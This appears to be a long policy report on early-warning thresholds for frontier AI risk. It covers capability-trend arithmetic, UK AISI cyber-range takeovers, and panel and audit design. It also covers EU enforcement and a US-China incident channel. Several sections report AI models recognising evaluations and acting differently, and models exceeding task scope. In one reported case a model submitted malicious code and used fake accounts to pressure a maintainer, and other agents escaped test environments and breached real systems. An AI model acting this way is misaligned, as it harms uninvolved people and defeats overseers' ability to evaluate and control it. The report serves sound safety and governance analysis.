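An early-warning threshold is useful only if the measurement behind it is accurate and it is set far enough below the red line to leave time to act. Test results and incidents from 2026 give reasons to doubt that either condition is met.

### How much notice an alarm gives

One widely followed measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

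Suppose a regulator draws a red line at a time horizon of 160 hours (a hypothetical figure), about a month of full-time work, because it expects a model at that level to carry out a damaging attack from start to finish. Going from 27 hours to 160 takes just over two and a half doublings, so at the present pace models would reach the line in about nine months.

The notice an alarm gives is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the alarm and the line:

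notice = 3.6 months × log₂(160 ÷ alarm level in hours)

If hospitals and banks need six months to prepare, the alarm has to go off when models reach about 50 hours, which would happen in about three months. An alarm at 128 hours, or 80% of the line, would give only five weeks' notice.

Suppose the test understates ability by half, so a model that scores 50 hours can do 100. The alarm then goes off one doubling, or 3.6 months, late, which cuts the six months' notice to 2.4. To get the full six months, the regulator would have to set the alarm at a score of 25 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

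Errors of this size are realistic. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, a shift that large would change the notice by more than four months. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would shorten the notice by between one and two months.

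The regulator also has to account for changes in how fast horizons grow. An alarm set at 88 hours would have given at least six months' notice when horizons doubled every seven months, but at today's pace it would give about three months.

Doublings of the time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks. Moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier for them than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If there is another easy stretch between 27 and 160 hours, models could cross it much faster than the trend suggests. Testing for one with 50 new tasks of 160 hours each, with two people attempting every task, would take 16,000 hours of skilled work, or about eight years for one person.

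Some sceptics think the indicators would give warning far too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if real work is the right measure, the hypothetical threshold could be more than two years away. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

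The right measure depends on the risk. Benchmarks may be a better guide to some cyberattacks than to most jobs, because someone breaking into a network knows at once whether an attempt has worked, as on a benchmark, whereas office work is full of vague instructions and unstated preferences.

Outsiders also learn of a model's time horizon late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all, because METR has limited capacity. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before release and testers then need another month, outsiders get three months' notice instead of six.

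### Five months to build a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a whole range, a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours.

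AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range in every run they completed. The table adds figures from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Complete takeovers |
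|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small company, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
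| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no planted way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

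The result has limits because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

The tests gave some early warning. The April result came seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI used it to urge organisations to install updates and tighten access. But AISI misjudged how long the next range would remain difficult for models, and the number of takeovers proved a poor warning indicator. On Zero Energy, results went from no takeovers to a takeover in every attempt between one tested model and the next, so an alarm set at one success in ten would have given a regulator no warning.

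Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting full takeovers. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so progress was visible well before takeovers became routine. Once a model succeeds every time, cost can serve as an indicator instead. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100% on Zero Energy, but a typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

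These tests can also understate a model's ability. In April, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker with more money could have gone further. Results also take time to publish. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

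Tests with several levels of difficulty can still measure improvement at the highest level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so a regulator could still set a warning threshold below that level.

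### When a model recognises the test

All these figures depend on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also describes capabilities as "jagged", because a model that does well on a difficult task may fail at a simpler one. Regulators can therefore overestimate a model's general ability from a high score, as well as miss dangerous capabilities because of a low one.

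AI models now very commonly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a check on whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, counting transcripts in which evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models.

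The figures for Anthropic's audits come from cheema (2026), who complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how recognising a test changes what the model does. The effect could be trivial or enormous. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the cases where it suspects nothing. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, that rate is 25%.

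That is the worst case, but the error may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought the people involved were real.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters most for red lines on conduct, because the model can simply behave well while testers are watching. Success on a test of ability shows that the model has the skill. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have taken over Zero Energy 12 times without the skill to do so, whatever it believed about its surroundings. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may not have used it.

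### Power seeking and the incidents of 2026

Tests are least informative for the IDAIS red line on power seeking, and most of the recent evidence comes from incidents. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cyber evaluations had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model exceeded the scope of the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time.

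In the worst incident, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people, so belief in a simulation only partly excuses its behaviour. Models from other providers produced similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the setting is simulated.

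Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training improved them or they were more aware of being tested. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because only an improvement from training would carry over to real use.

OpenAI's models have shown related behaviour. GPT-6 Astra used fake identities and attacked simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of AISI's runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Other agents got into real systems. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July during a cyber evaluation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's report.

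Whether these systems have crossed the line drawn in the Beijing statement depends on what "unduly" increasing power means. If it means taking more access than the operators granted, some of them have. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had set, and published accounts do not describe it gathering power for later use, but the Beijing wording makes no exception for a system that exceeds its access to finish its task.

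### Copying and improving

Researchers have argued for two years about whether models can copy themselves. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, and concluded that AI had crossed the red line. But the models were running on machines that already held their weights, and no one was trying to stop them. Copying files under those conditions is much easier than escaping a company's data centre, renting computers and staying online.

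In 2025, AISI separately tested the component tasks of the harder version of self-replication. The best model completed most of them at least some of the time but struggled with the hardest variants, and the researchers saw no credible threat of replication yet. Containment incidents since then have made one of the tasks, getting past the boundaries of a test, look easier. A model would still need to copy out its weights and find somewhere to run them.

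The evidence on self-improvement is more worrying, though harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

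Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted quite well. That acceleration would be milder but still within METR's range.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but weaker evidence that progress would then accelerate uncontrollably, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. The Beijing line prohibits a system from improving itself without human approval and assistance, and neither conclusion describes such a system.

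A warning can come too late even if the line is intact. The acceleration began around October 2025 and METR published its estimate in November 2026, so an alarm based on the pace of progress would have sounded about a year late. Faster progress also shortens the notice given by any alarm set beforehand. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the alarm at 50 hours would give three months' notice instead of six.

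### Cyberattacks, weapons and deception

Models are closest to the risk threshold on cyberattacks, and on ability alone they have probably crossed it. A system that can take over a hardened network unaided for $168 could surely cause serious losses at a company with ordinary defences. A model reaches OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. AISI considers that its results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. It is still uncertain how these models would perform against active defenders.

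For biological and chemical weapons, developers usually find that they can't rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Companies have good reason to act on this finding, but it gives little indication of how far a model is from a risk threshold, since it could apply to a model that helps novices slightly or to one that helps them a great deal. Testers can't settle the matter by letting people try to make a real weapon, so they rely on harmless substitutes and on questions about individual steps.

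Mythos 5's invalid justifications and models' growing recognition of tests are both steps towards the line on deception. Investigators caught Mythos 5, so it was not deceiving them consistently. Because a system that had fully crossed the line would pass the tests, indicators of deception have to come from partial or clumsy attempts by earlier models. AISI has found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, which is a warning of this kind.

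### Yellow lines in Shanghai

The July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is one of the few schemes that set warning levels below red lines and publish test results against them. To decide what to measure, its authors consider the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. The two lines then create three zones, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes:

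- Green: the risk is manageable, and the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the model has passed an early-warning indicator, so the developer must strengthen safeguards and control its release.
- Red: the risk is intolerable, and the developer must suspend development, release or both.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework also recommends that developers predict a model's capabilities before development, using scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training. A developer could train several small models, plot their scores and extrapolate to the larger one. This could add months of warning because the estimate is made before the model is built. The method works best when scores rise smoothly, and would have been little help with a test like Zero Energy, where scores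 jumped from zero to the maximum.

In the laboratory's tests, every model was in the green or yellow zone, below the red lines. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for self-replication and deception. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. The self-replication results contradict the Fudan team's claim that models had already crossed that red line. The two groups disagree mostly about how demanding the test should be.

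The results also give a rough idea of lead time. In July 2025 no model that the laboratory tested had passed the warning level for cyberattacks. Nine months later Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, and seven months after that GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy. The British and Chinese tests covered different models and used different methods, so these intervals are not exact measures of lead time. But a government that relied on annual tests could have gone from a green result to a complete takeover of a simulated network without getting a yellow result in between.

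Models with downloadable weights need a wider gap, because nobody can recall them once they are released. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a separate framework for such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). With a developer involved, someone is more likely to use the framework before a release.

### Signals from outside the test lab

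Since models recognise tests, indicators from real use are attractive, and incident reports are the most obvious of these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies more than 1,400 incidents by type of harm. A regulator could watch for an increase in one type of incident, such as agents exceeding their permissions.

A count of reported incidents can mislead. If reported incidents double in a year while the number of agents in use quadruples, reported incidents per agent have halved. The total could also rise because journalists are paying more attention, or fall because companies have stopped reporting. To calculate a rate, a regulator would need to know how many agents are running and for how long, and it is mainly the developers who have that information.

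Incidents can still happen before test results are published. The Hugging Face breach happened months before AISI published its findings on Zero Energy, and OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. A regulator waiting for a model to beat the hardest range would have learned from news reports that AI agents could break into a real company.

Researchers can also measure how much AI speeds people up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. Because the task stays the same, METR could repeat the experiment with each new model to track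 the trend. One task is a narrow basis for a warning about AI research in general, but the measure includes work that people and models do together, which tests of a model alone leave out.

The abilities of closed models may be the best early indicator of what openly available models will be able to do. In AISI's internal cyber tests in 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models by six to ten months. AISI has since found a smaller gap, though it cautions that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability. If open models took six months to match the Astra models' result on Zero Energy, anyone could download a system capable of that result by about June 2027. A hospital that starts replacing its outdated software now would have until then to finish.

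## Who sets and checks thresholds, and what follows when one is crossed

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a few days before its release. But OpenAI had written the threshold for dangerous cyber capability, judged how close its models were to it, and decided to go ahead with the release. Respondents to the OECD survey would have given most of these tasks to someone other than the developer.

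### Who should set a threshold

Schuett and colleagues put five possible answers to their respondents.

| Who sets thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels, for example of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
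| AI companies alone | -1.43 |

The survey's example of the joint option was governments setting outer bounds and companies setting their own thresholds within them, which is very close to the division of labour Michelle Donelan described at the Seoul summit. Respondents were neutral about the joint option. They disliked the fourth option, a temporary period of self-regulation, almost as much as permanent self-regulation, perhaps because they doubted it would end.

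Respondents agreed that whoever sets thresholds should still take input from AI companies (1.12), along with academic and research institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Support for input from the general public was weaker (0.66). Some participants warned that the public, including the people most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

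That worry applies to only half of setting a threshold. A hospital manager can't say which test score makes a model dangerous, but she knows better than any AI researcher how long her wards can run without computers. A panel could let specialists decide which test scores signal danger and ask everyone how much disruption they could withstand.

### When a panel disagrees

The survey did not ask how a panel should reach a decision, which matters as much as who sits on it. Suppose a five-member panel must choose the success rate on a hacking test at which extra safeguards become compulsory. A charity wants 5%, a university and a government each want 10%, a hospital group wants 30% and an AI company wants 50%.

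If the members decide by majority vote, they will probably end up at 10%, the middle of the five answers. If they take the average, they get 21%. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would need extra safeguards under the first rule but not the second. If the decision must be unanimous, the outcome depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. The company can hold out if failure means there is no threshold, and the charity can hold out if failure means nobody may release a model.

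Whoever appoints the panel also has a lot of influence. Replacing the charity with a second AI company that wants 50% would move the middle answer from 10% to 30%.

A panel also has no power to fine anyone. Respondents wanted government authorities to be able to enforce thresholds, so a government would have to adopt the panel's number. To fit both preferences, the panel could recommend a threshold and the government could decide whether to adopt it. Britain sets its limits on carbon emissions this way. An independent committee recommends a limit, and a government that chooses a different one has to publish its reasons. Respondents opposed letting governments set thresholds alone. This arrangement would give the panel a role, but the government would still make the final decision.

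Panels can also be slow. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. A panel that took a year to agree on a limit would be setting it for models that were no longer the most capable, so it would need a provisional limit in effect while it deliberated.

### Who checks, and what they need to see

Respondents most favoured having accredited third parties check thresholds (1.28), followed by state actors (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Many respondents must have agreed with more than one of these options, which are compatible. For example, a company could test its own model first, an accredited auditor could repeat the most important tests, and a regulator could check a sample of the audits.

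Support fell to 0.46 when the statement allowed auditors without accreditation, and opinions on this were among the most divided in the survey. Accreditation means another body has confirmed that an auditor is competent and independent. The survey did not specify which body would do this or who would pay for the audits. A developer that pays its auditor can switch to a different one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed.

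At their Venice meeting, the IDAIS scientists proposed a larger role for governments. Developers in each country would show a domestic authority that their systems won't cross red lines. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure every state adopts a minimum set of measures, such as registering models. Later it could set standards for checking that countries apply the rules at home. The scientists suggested that states could enforce the rules on one another by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

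The body would check governments as well as companies, which would make it much more than a network of auditors. Without such checks, a country might accredit lenient auditors to attract AI companies. The signatories accepted that national rules would vary, but wanted countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. Such recognition is safe only if even the weakest assessor is good enough.

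The information an external checker needs depends on the claim being checked. Schuett and colleagues say it is "unclear" what that information should be, but suggest it will probably include descriptions of the system, test results, safeguards and the thresholds themselves. IDAIS asked for access to developers' staff, systems and records. The table applies these ideas to particular claims.

| A developer's claim | What an outsider would need |
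|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | The model itself, to try better prompts and tools, and records of every test run |
| The tested model is the one on sale | A way to compare the two sets of weights |
| The safeguards stop most misuse | Access with the filters switched on and off, and records of attempts to get past them |
| The company would stop if a test went badly | Interviews with staff, and documents showing who can overrule the safety team |
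| The training run was as large as declared | Records of chip use |

Companies have good reasons to refuse some of this, because the weights are their most valuable property and every copy increases the risk of theft. IDAIS therefore called for research into verification methods that are secure and protect privacy.

Checking that a developer sells the same model that was tested is fairly easy. The developer runs the weights through a standard formula that turns them into a short code, and changing even one weight changes the code. An auditor tests the model on the developer's computers and records its code. After release, the auditor asks for the code of the model that customers are using. If the two codes match, the weights are the same, and the auditor never had to take a copy of them. The auditor still has to be sure that the developer computed the second code from the right file. Audit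 trails and special features on the chips, both of which IDAIS listed as possible methods, could help with that.

The scientists hoped that similar methods would eventually let states check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. They saw arms control as a precedent, since trusted verification had allowed rival states to make agreements. But verification can't show whether a threshold is in the right place, because an auditor could confirm everything in a company's test report even if the threshold were far too high.

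### What the EU can enforce

The European Union comes closest to having the kind of authority the respondents and scientists wanted. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

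The EU itself sets only some of the thresholds. The AI Act sets one for compute, while dangerous capabilities are covered by a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the law. The code has each developer define its own tiers of risk and decide which risks are acceptable, so the Commission would often be checking a company against limits the company wrote itself. This is still a big advance on the Seoul commitments, because someone outside the company can now demand the evidence.

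The first test of these powers is under way. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

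Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could act against a dangerous model on the market but might be unable to act if an unreleased model broke into a hospital's computer systems during a test. The IDAIS scheme would cover this case, because it applies to training as well as release.

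The inquiries also concern something that has already gone wrong. An early-warning system is for stopping a company when a test shows that its model is near a threshold, and the Commission is not known to have done this.

### What should happen after a crossing

Respondents to the OECD's survey wanted what happens after a threshold is crossed to depend on the kind of threshold. The table compares their answers, and a dash means the survey had no such statement.

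| If a model exceeds | Tell the board | Tell an independent public body | Tell the government | What to do about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 | Pause development and deployment (1.27) |
| A capability threshold | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 | Add safeguards (1.23); prepare a safety case (0.97); pause if no safeguards are adequate (0.83) |
| A compute threshold | – | 0.79 | 0.65 | Assess the risks further (0.97) |
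| A risk threshold | – | – | – | Examine the system further before deployment (1.49) |

They also agreed that companies should make it public when a model exceeds any threshold (0.81).

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed more strongly with adding safeguards and with further scrutiny than with telling the public. The researchers understate this agreement in their executive summary, where they write that experts agreed on reporting but otherwise did not agree on what companies should do. Respondents were less sure about pausing. Support for a pause was 1.27 for a red line and 0.83 for a capability threshold, even though the second statement applied only where the company could not find adequate safeguards. An earlier statement without that condition, on whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development, scored 0.50.

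The conditions for ending a pause also differ. A developer that pauses at a capability threshold, as the survey defined it, can resume once its safeguards are good enough. For a red line, respondents endorsed a pause "until the red lines are no longer crossed". By definition, safeguards can't reverse the crossing, so the developer would have to remove the ability itself. Teaching a model to refuse requests doesn't remove it, because people can often get round the refusals. A pause at a red line could easily be permanent for that model, so it is surprising that respondents favoured it so much more than a pause at a capability threshold. They may have pictured red lines as very remote, or thought that anything called a red line ought to stop people.

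A rule to pause "if safeguards are inadequate" also depends on who judges their adequacy, and it has little force if the developer does so alone. Survey respondents were close to neutral (0.48) on giving companies the main responsibility for identifying and implementing safeguards, and this was one of the more divisive statements.

In the public consultation, 15 participants proposed continuous monitoring and testing for systems above a threshold, 13 wanted accountability and liability rules, 10 wanted detailed requirements for safeguards, and 5 wanted outside evaluation through licensing or certification. Unlike the other measures, liability does not need a regulator to judge the safeguards beforehand, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to be careful. But it works poorly for the worst disasters, in which the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

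### Who hears about it first

The consequence on which private-sector respondents differed most from others was telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Private-sector respondents agreed with this less strongly (0.50) than others did (1.33), but their group was small, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.35 points.

Companies' reluctance matters because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. If a company finds a dangerous ability in one and keeps quiet, nobody else is likely to know. Even a serious incident can fall outside mandatory reporting rules, as Californian officials said of the Hugging Face breach.

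Respondents slightly preferred notifying an independent public body over notifying the government. The difference may not mean much, because some of the survey's examples of independent bodies are not clearly separate from government. The examples were the EU AI Office, the US Federal Trade Commission and AI safety institutes. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Britain's institute is part of a government department.

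A plausible reason for the weaker support for publication is that a company announcing that its unreleased model can break into banks would also be showing criminals and foreign spies which weights are worth stealing. The company could tell a regulator at once and the public later, after strengthening its security. Outsiders would then need some assurance that the public will be told by a set date.

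### Warnings between governments

Harm from AI could cross borders, so one country may depend on another to warn it. In Venice, the IDAIS scientists proposed emergency agreements under which governments would arrange in advance how to warn each other and would also set tripwires.

A tripwire is an event that sets off a response agreed beforehand. For example, two governments might agree that if a model copies its own weights out of a company's servers, the home government will tell the other within 12 hours, and both will ask their cloud companies to look for the copy. Agreeing in advance means nobody has to negotiate while the copy is spreading.

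The signatories wanted states to first create authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and then have these authorities draw up a global plan together. This order makes sense because a government has to know about an incident before it can warn its neighbours.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in general terms for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He called for early-warning systems again in 2026. Such systems could help China detect an incident, but his statements do not commit the country to telling anyone else about it.

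The United Nations offers a forum for such commitments but has not produced any. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 scientists who will summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The panel could warn governments about a general trend, as climate scientists do, but it has no right to inspect a company's model. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI, so they can't address Washington and Beijing's greatest worry, that one of them will mistake an AI accident for an attack.

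### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that he did not explain how the system would work.

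Within a week, both governments had agreed to a version of it. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

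The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first exchange took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This link to trade talks gave the dialogue senior participants and a regular schedule. It also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue, and the leaders had extended their trade truce by only two months.

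On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange might eventually let the two countries compare test results for similar dangers. But in September Trump had also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

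The channel still has no threshold of its own. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides would benefit from named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. He thought the arrangement could work without strategic trust, since both countries need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

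The Hugging Face breach shows why classification matters. Lim and Kok describe the attackers as a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously. Suppose a similar swarm had broken into the computers of a Chinese power company. Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and would have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. For a warning to help, several things would have to happen quickly:

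1. OpenAI notices the breach and works out that its own agents are responsible.
2. It tells the US government, which at present it might not be legally required to do.
3. An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. A Chinese official takes the call and passes the message to someone with the authority to hold back a response.

The last step has failed before. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest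 network.

The first two steps depend on companies, which have no announced role in the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the notification system an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubts whether the two governments will use it well.

### Red lines for armed forces

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had published more detailed proposals. Both take part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts. Their proposals appear in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

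Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its orders or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack could struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang proposes that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, and wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that a defensive AI system could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

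Unlike the IDAIS red lines, these limit what armed forces do with AI, whatever the models are capable of, so a developer could not cross them by training a model. Compliance is also harder for outsiders to verify, since neither country will let the other inspect its nuclear command systems. Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" addresses part of this problem. Without that definition, a country could claim to comply if an officer had two seconds to cancel an attack that a machine had already chosen.

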